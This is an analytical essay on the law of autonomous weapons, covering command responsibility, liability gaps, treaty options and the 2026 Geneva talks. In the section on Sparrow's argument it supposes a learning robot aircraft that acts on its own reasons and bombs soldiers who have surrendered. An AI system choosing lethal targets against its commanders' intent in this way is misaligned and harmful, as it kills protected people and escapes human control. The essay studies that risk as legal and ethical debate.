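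Even a perfect legal review would leave open O'Meara's question, "who does your ethics?" Article 36 does not require an ethical assessment, so a weapon can pass without anyone asking whether it is a good idea. By Iacovelli's account, the Miami panelists expected the decision to rest with officials "in a bureaucratic drill" who were unlikely to request a wider discussion, and they thought Congress unlikely to reject a major weapon. O'Meara wanted people "steeped in ethics", not 25-year-olds, to choose targets, but an autonomous weapon shifts part of that choice to the people who write its targeting criteria. Those writers may be just as young, and they probably know less about the law of war than a young officer does.

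### Command responsibility

If a robot kills unlawfully despite these checks, the legal question is who is responsible. O'Meara and his co-authors describe command responsibility as the liability of superiors who fail to act when illegal conduct is foreseeable. They base it on a kind of contract in which soldiers act and their superiors decide when and how.

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Customary law contains a similar rule.

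Effective control means the practical power to prevent or punish. A commander can reprogram a robot or switch it off, so he controls it more completely than he controls a platoon, unless the enemy jams the radio link. But command responsibility also requires that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a crime requires a guilty mind. A robot has no guilty mind, so if it shoots a man who is surrendering, no subordinate has committed a crime for which the commander could be held responsible.

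The knowledge requirement fits better, and it connects responsibility to the weapons review. If the approval limits Buchan's vehicle to clear weather and a colonel sends it into a town during a storm, he can hardly claim he had no reason to expect mistakes. But if the vehicle does something that no test had revealed, he has a good defense. A thorough review therefore makes it easier to hold commanders responsible, provided they receive the results, while a careless review makes it easier for them to excuse their mistakes.

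Prevention also makes sense for machines, since a commander can withdraw a faulty model from service, but punishment does not. O'Meara and his co-authors cite the philosopher Peter Asaro, who doubts that a robot can be punished in any meaningful way, because ideas such as deterrence and rehabilitation do not seem to apply to it.

Command responsibility therefore applies mainly when another human is between the commander and the robot. If a captain knowingly releases a robot to kill shoppers in a market, he is guilty because he launched the attack. The general above him may be liable for failing to stop or punish the captain, just as if the captain had used artillery.

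### Sparrow's argument and the replies

Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that responsibility can disappear altogether. His premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. He imagines an advanced robot aircraft that learns from experience, acts for reasons of its own and deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signaled their surrender. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

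- The programmer may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets. The more it learns, the less its behavior reflects the original code, and blaming the programmer becomes like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- The commanding officer accepts responsibility for shells that go astray. But the aircraft chose its target, and the officer's orders influenced that choice without determining it.
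- The machine can't bear the blame because nobody can punish it. Punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares them with child soldiers, whom adults can't fully control and who aren't fully responsible for their acts. O'Meara and his co-authors summarize the argument without taking a position on whether Sparrow is right. Human Rights Watch made a similar argument in 2012.

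Schmitt replied that humans still decide how to program and use the weapon. Anyone who programs a robot to commit war crimes is responsible for them, and so is a commander who knows about the programming and uses the robot anyway. Schmitt is right, but he doesn't answer Sparrow, because nobody in Sparrow's example intended the attack.

Reckless deployment is a better answer. A commander who releases a machine near civilians without being able to predict what it will do has taken a serious risk with their lives, so its unpredictability is a reason to blame him. But courts differ on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. National military law can go further. An American court-martial,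 for example, can convict an officer of dereliction of duty, or of manslaughter through culpable negligence.

When a commander has taken every reasonable precaution, there may be no guilty person, but the state remains responsible. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations.

The law already tolerates such an outcome when humans make the mistake. The United States punished nobody for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability. Sparrow could reply that a government payment does not replace holding a person responsible for the deaths. How much this matters depends on whether a robot's mistake is more like a malfunction or a soldier's crime. If a weapon that recognizes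 the shape of a tank sometimes hits a bulldozer, that seems more like a malfunction. Sparrow's argument is stronger against the machine he imagined, which learns and makes its own choices.

### Programmers and universal jurisdiction

O'Meara and his co-authors are more willing than Sparrow to hold the programmer liable. They suggest that liability might "reach back" to a civilian who failed to write code that recognizes a white flag, or who tried and failed to include protected buildings such as hospitals, schools and places of worship in the program. Sparrow's objection has little force in the first case, because somebody left out a function that the law obviously required and the machine did not learn anything unexpected.

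It is less clear what the programmer would be liable for. Forgetting a white flag is usually negligence, which is rarely enough for a war crime, and the article doesn't identify another offense. Civil suits are also difficult in the United States. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued both the government and companies that had helped to build the Aegis system, but in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because American law bars such suits over combat activities in wartime. It may also be unfair to hold a programmer liable for following a specification that never mentioned surrender. The officials who wrote the specification and approved the weapon seem at least as much to blame.

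O'Meara and his co-authors suggest universal jurisdiction as one way to prosecute such officials. It lets a state prosecute certain crimes, including piracy, genocide and war crimes, even if the state has no connection with the place, the suspect or the victims. They describe a trend toward using it against people who field unlawful weapons, though the cases up to then had mostly concerned genocide, torture, rendition and illegal interrogation. They evidently mean that prosecutions over weapons could follow, but their sentence as printed means the opposite, almost certainly because a "not" is missing.

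Even in 2011 this was optimistic. Of their three examples, Belgium had repealed its broad universal jurisdiction law in 2003 under American pressure, and Spain had narrowed its own in 2009. Universal jurisdiction also requires a crime, and an official who approves an unlawful weapon has not necessarily committed one. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to use certain weapons, such as poison, gas and expanding bullets. It covers other indiscriminate or needlessly cruel weapons only if states ban them comprehensively and list them in an annex. The ICRC noted in 2006 that this annex did not yet exist. Amendments in 2017 added biological weapons, undetectable fragments and blinding lasers, but not autonomous weapons. A prosecutor would probably have to wait until a robot had killed unlawfully, and then prove that the official had knowingly contributed to the crime.

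## Whether existing law is enough

Criminal trials begin only after someone has died, so existing law has to restrain armies and designers beforehand. O'Meara and his co-authors judge the rules on military robots by four features that they think successful systems of governance share:

- **Clear expectations:** the rules identify the precise problem to solve or change to make.
- **Realistic aims:** people can follow the rules under existing political, cultural and legal constraints.
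- **Inclusion:** everyone with a stake takes some part in making the rules.
- **Measurable results:** someone can evaluate whether the rules work, and amend them if they don't.

The greatest strength of the law of armed conflict is its realism. It tolerates some civilian deaths and judges commanders by what they could reasonably have expected. Governments rejected medical thresholds proposed by the Red Cross that would have outlawed many ordinary weapons.

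The law's expectations are less clear. The 1907 rule on drifting mines sets a time limit of one hour, but the proportionality rule has no numerical threshold. No treaty gives engineers a figure for how often a robot may mistake civilians for fighters.

Inclusion is weak because governments write the treaties, while engineers and software companies decide much of what a robot does. O'Meara and his co-authors found that professional codes deal mostly with clients, competitors and matters such as privacy. American civil engineers must "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public", which gives little guidance to someone designing a gun. A pledge printed for engineering graduates at Berkeley in 1998 is too restrictive to give much guidance either, because its signers promise not to use their education for any purpose intended to harm human beings. Read literally, that rules out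 all weapons work.

Existing law probably does worst on measurable results. A strike's legality depends on what the commander expected, which outsiders seldom learn, and governments keep most weapons reviews secret.

O'Meara and his co-authors conclude that present governance of military robots appears "wholly inadequate to the task", but add that there is considerable professional, national and international infrastructure to build on. The two judgments are compatible, because rules that fail in practice can still supply the principles and institutions for a better system.

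The verdict is somewhat harsh, because the tests suit a regulatory agency better than a general body of law. Negligence law sets no numerical standard either, only "reasonable care", but courts apply it to thousands of accidents and publish their reasons. Courts rarely rule on a decision to attack a target, so the law of armed conflict may need decided cases more than sharper wording.

The co-authors also say better governance should lead innovators to consider long-term effects and help users know the likely consequences of a technology, ideally while engineers are still designing it. They want to achieve this without "too heavy of a legislative hand".

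### The argument that the law falls short

O'Meara and his co-authors give their argument in three sentences. Its steps are:

1. The principles of the law of armed conflict apply to lethal autonomous robots and limit their development and use.
2. The meaning of the principles is ambiguous, and their binding force is uncertain.
3. Principles with these faults are unlikely to constrain the robots adequately on their own.
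4. More oversight "may therefore be warranted".

Hardly anyone disputes that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. In 2019 the members of the 1980 convention on conventional weapons adopted eleven guiding principles on these weapons, the first of which is that this law applies to them in full.

The claim about binding force is mostly wrong for the principles that matter most, distinction and proportionality, which are customary law and so bind every state. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General on autonomous weapons, the ICRC cites customary Rule 12, which defines indiscriminate attacks, and Rule 14, on proportionality. O'Meara and his co-authors accept that the United States generally honors both principles. They also mention in a footnote that customary law can sometimes bind states without their approval and that states can't always withdraw from it. Their doubt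 is justified for the duty to review new weapons, but not for the rules on whom an army may attack.

The claim about ambiguity is much stronger. In 2023 a UN group of government experts agreed that control over autonomous weapons is needed to uphold distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. But "control" could mean approving every shot, or choosing an area and a time limit and then leaving, so two governments could accept the group's wording and field very different weapons.

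Ambiguous law can still restrain soldiers if someone turns it into clear orders. Military lawyers write rules of engagement, and instructors drill soldiers in them. O'Meara did this work himself, and his claim in Miami that such teaching has saved many lives is plausible. For a robot, an engineer has to put the lesson into code or training data, and decide in advance how to handle the doubtful cases that an instructor would discuss with a class.

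Iacovelli recorded O'Meara's other remark in Miami, that he "doesn't want to fight fair", and it makes the third step more convincing. Law most easily restrains a general who thinks this way when obeying it sacrifices little or protects his own troops. A soldier who accepts an enemy's surrender can hope for the same treatment, but an army that sends machines has fewer people for the enemy to capture, which weakens one selfish reason for obeying the law. The general's interest also conflicts most with restraint when a new weapon offers a large advantage, so somebody else has to apply the law then.

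The conclusion still holds despite the error about customary law, partly because it is so modest. It leaves open whether the extra oversight should come from a treaty, a code of conduct or better use of the existing rules.

### Adapting the law step by step

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think states can adapt existing law to autonomous weapons. Anderson and Waxman are American law professors, and Reisner formerly headed the Israeli military's international law department. They accept that these weapons pose special risks, but they call an outright ban misguided and instead propose a three-tiered process for regulating development, deployment and use.

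Anderson and colleagues expect autonomy to arrive in small steps. An early robot might search for enemy weapons and alert a soldier, who decides whether to fire. A later model might attack unless the soldier vetoes it. Another might fire on its own but need approval from higher command when the predicted civilian harm exceeds a certain level. They call the line between a highly automated weapon and an autonomous one thin and unstable, so a ban on everything beyond it would lead to endless disputes about where it lies.

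Small steps are also a problem for their own approach, as weekly software updates are for a weapons review. Lawyers may approve each step without ever deciding whether they would have approved the final weapon.

Anderson and colleagues also argue that faster weapons can spare civilians, because less can change between identifying a target and hitting it. In Libya in 2011, NATO's piloted aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit moving vehicles accurately in towns. NATO asked the United States for surveillance drones and then for armed ones. This example helps explain why armies want drones, but it is weak evidence for autonomy because people controlled those drones remotely.

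In 2014 the most advanced systems mostly defended ships and bases against other machines, and Anderson and colleagues expected genuine autonomy to remain rare for the foreseeable future. That left time to adapt the law. In a position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) describes a recent trend toward looser limits on where and against what armies use such weapons. It warns that this trend, along with swarms and the use of AI in targeting, could erode existing legal limits. Adapting the law step by step works only if lawyers keep up with new weapons. So few countries are known to review them that most governments don't seem to be trying to keep up.

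### The case for a treaty

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026), the ICRC accepts that existing law already restricts autonomous weapons but argues that it "does not provide all the answers". The ICRC wants new binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. The rules would limit other autonomous weapons by type of target and by the area, duration and scale of use.

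How much of this would be new is clearer from the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). By August 2026 the experts had a draft that prohibited weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for human judgment and control, and for tests in realistic conditions. The ICRC thought the draft good enough to start negotiations, but wanted two additions so that a treaty would not "merely restate" existing law:

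- a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers, or whose target profile represents people
- a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships

The ICRC illustrates the second rule with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use. An autonomous weapon released while the soldiers were aboard might strike after they had left. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object in that time.

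Much of the disagreement with Anderson and colleagues is about these additions, which would forbid some attacks that are lawful today. Without them, a treaty would mostly spell out duties that states already have, and national reviews and policies could do that too.

The ICRC defends the ban on autonomous weapons that target people by saying it is hard to envisage realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of violations. A closed border strip such as the Korean Demilitarized Zone may be a counterexample. O'Meara and his co-authors mention that developers were already building an armed robotic platform for that zone. Few civilians go there, but defectors do cross it, and a machine that fires at any human shape would kill them. If a machine could reliably recognize raised hands, the legal objection would be weaker. The ICRC also worries that police forces, armed groups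 and criminals would acquire such weapons, and a more reliable machine would not remove that worry.

Its preferred precedent is the 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread. The comparison is rather weak, because armies could give up one type of weapon without much loss, whereas autonomy could improve nearly everything they own. O'Meara and his co-authors also point out that the protocol prohibits the use and transfer of blinding lasers but lets states develop and stockpile them.

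### What a treaty could limit

O'Meara and his co-authors treat existing arms treaties as a menu of six kinds of limit. Each would meet a difficulty with autonomous weapons.

| What the treaty limits | Existing example | Difficulty with autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Members of the biological weapons treaty must destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful use | A cargo robot can become a weapon when someone adds a gun and new software |
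| Research and development | The chemical weapons treaty bans developing chemical munitions | Civilian companies develop much of the same technology for cars and factories |
| Testing | A 1963 treaty bans nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Fewer tests would make the weapons less reliable |
| Deployment | A 2002 treaty capped American and Russian strategic warheads | Inspectors could count drones but not see which ones can attack on their own |
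| Transfer | Nuclear powers may not give nuclear weapons to others | Code is easy to copy |
| Use | The 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers in war | After a strike, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a person chose the target |

A limit on testing would be harmful because reviewers need test results to keep unreliable weapons out of service. A limit on use fits the law of armed conflict best and would be the most sensible kind of treaty, but O'Meara and his co-authors warn that limits based on intended use are exceptionally difficult to verify without intrusive inspections.

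They also list weaknesses that all such treaties share. Treaties bind states directly but terrorist groups only through national laws. States can refuse to join, or join and later leave. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the anti-personnel mine treaty because they feared Russia. The UN Security Council can impose binding rules on every state, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto them.

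### Soft law

Because treaties are slow to negotiate and hard to update, O'Meara and his co-authors expected soft law, such as codes of conduct, to come first. Their most successful example comes from genetics. Scientists at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, drew up safety guidelines for experiments with recombinant DNA. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health made the guidelines binding on the researchers it funded, and scientists around the world have largely complied.

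Asilomar is an encouraging case, but the geneticists there shared a fear of accidents, and many depended on one funder. Rival armies have no common funder, and each may fear that the other will ignore the code. A defense ministry can impose conditions on its own contractors, as the Pentagon does through Directive 3000.09, but it can't impose them on an enemy. Codes can also compete, as they did in synthetic biology, where three groups proposed different security codes and nobody had the authority to decide which took precedence.

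Regular meetings between officials might achieve more. The 41 countries in the Australia Group agreed on lists of materials useful for chemical and biological weapons, and each controls its own exports of them, although no treaty compels it to. For robots, O'Meara and his co-authors suggest that governments could share technical information about how to verify a future agreement, or commit to a limited moratorium on deployment.

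Their last option, a framework convention, lies between soft law and a treaty. Governments first agree on little more than regular meetings and a procedure for adding detailed protocols. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer began that way and led to the Montreal Protocol. But the 1980 convention on conventional weapons already has this structure, and its ban on blinding lasers was added as a protocol. Governments could use the same procedure for autonomous weapons, but they have not agreed on what a protocol should say.

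### The Geneva talks and the decision of November 2026

O'Meara and his co-authors wrote in 2011 that formal treaties might not be practicable "at least in the short term". That has proved true for longer than "short term" suggests. Members of the 1980 convention held their first extensive discussion of autonomous weapons in May 2014. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on governments to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026. According to *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 152 states then voted for a resolution in the UN General Assembly. Treaty negotiations had still not begun when the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026.

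Soft law did come first, with the guiding principles of 2019 and a nonbinding declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. O'Meara and his co-authors hoped that codes would be a step toward a treaty, but a government that dislikes treaties can also offer a declaration instead.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the conference to launch negotiations. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the request. According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Stanciuc reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026) that Russia blocked formal negotiations. According to ABC News' *Nations at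 UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons.

The talks ended on November 21. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that members had agreed "to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he explains that some countries objected to the word "negotiate" and that the members settled on "elaborate". Thoni expects the work to determine which weapons the law of armed conflict forbids and which ones states could regulate. The members have not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding, and because they act by consensus, Russia and the United States will have another chance to block it in 2028.

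ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could take a more negative view of it. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Three days later, according to the ICRC (2026), Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control.

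In line with O'Meara's remark about fighting fair, the countries with the technology are the most reluctant to limit it, and they benefit from the delay. O'Meara and his co-authors warned in 2011 that regulators at first know too little about a technology and later face too much momentum, and that there was little time left to act on robots. By 2026, activists said drones that could choose and strike targets on their own had appeared in some conflicts, though armies had not yet deployed them widely.

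Negotiations could start without consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out in August that 65 of the convention's members, a majority, could call a negotiating conference open to all states. If the support of around 100 countries is firm, there are enough votes to call one. In the 1990s, frustrated governments negotiated a mine ban outside the convention and had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China still haven't joined it.

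Such a treaty would add to its members' existing legal obligations only if it included something like the ICRC's two additions. If the major military powers joined a treaty without those additions, it would mainly repeat customary rules that already bind them. It could still clarify the rules, for example by specifying how much testing and human control they require, and O'Meara and his co-authors were right that the law needs such clarity.
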